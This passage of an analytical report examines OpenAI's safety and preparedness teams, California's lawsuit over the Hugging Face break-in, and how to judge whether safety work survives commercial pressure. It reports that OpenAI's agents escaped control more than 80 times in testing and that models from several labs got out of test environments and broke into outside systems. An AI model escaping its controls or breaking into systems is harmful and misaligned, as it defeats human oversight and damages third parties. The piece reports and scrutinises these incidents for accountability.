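A court can demand records that a company would not show an assessor it had invited. On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If he proves this, it would be direct evidence that warnings did not change decisions.

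According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

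OpenAI says California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company points to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general's office. The state's claims are still allegations.

The fines might not matter much to OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, although it could count violations differently. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those orders could cost OpenAI far more and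 force it to keep safeguards that its leaders might otherwise weaken.

### Weak teams or lasting work?

People who think separate safety teams are weak under commercial pressure can point to much of this history. OpenAI closed Superalignment within a year and kept changing the leadership of Preparedness. It has at least divided that team's work among specialists while preparing to sell shares. Anthropic, often seen as the more cautious company, withdrew its main promise to pause. Several of the strictest measures of 2026 came only after models had got out of their test environments.

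But a company can reorganise a team for ordinary reasons, and the work did not stop. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, a month after it supposedly disbanded the team, and restricted the release as a result. The work is also harder to abandon now because OpenAI has legal duties to meet through its governance framework, so someone at the company, in whatever team, has to keep assessing these risks.

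Astra's rating is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks, because the team may have designed the tests before July, and the break-in had made cybersecurity an emergency. A better sign would be whether OpenAI continues work that no release or law requires, such as long laboratory studies, new threat models and the search for dangers outside the current categories. A company can test every model on schedule while these slower projects gradually end. OpenAI hasn't published enough about them to show whether this is happening.

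Judging by the record as a whole, tests tied to a release seem able to survive the loss of a separate team. There is much less reason to expect that the slower work will survive it, or that any internal team could make leaders accept a long and costly delay.

Outsiders can't say more because they don't know how often the Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay, how often leadership agreed, or how many people worked on preparedness before and after July 2026.

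The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with companies that have no preparedness function. OpenAI and Anthropic both had one, and models from both still broke into outside systems, but there might have been more incidents, or worse ones, without it. Comparing incident counts wouldn't settle the question, because a company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer of its incidents. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents a year, and the first finds 80 of them while the second barely looks and finds five. The second would seem 16 times safer. A fair comparison would need companies with similarly capable models, and outside investigators who searched both companies' records in the same way.
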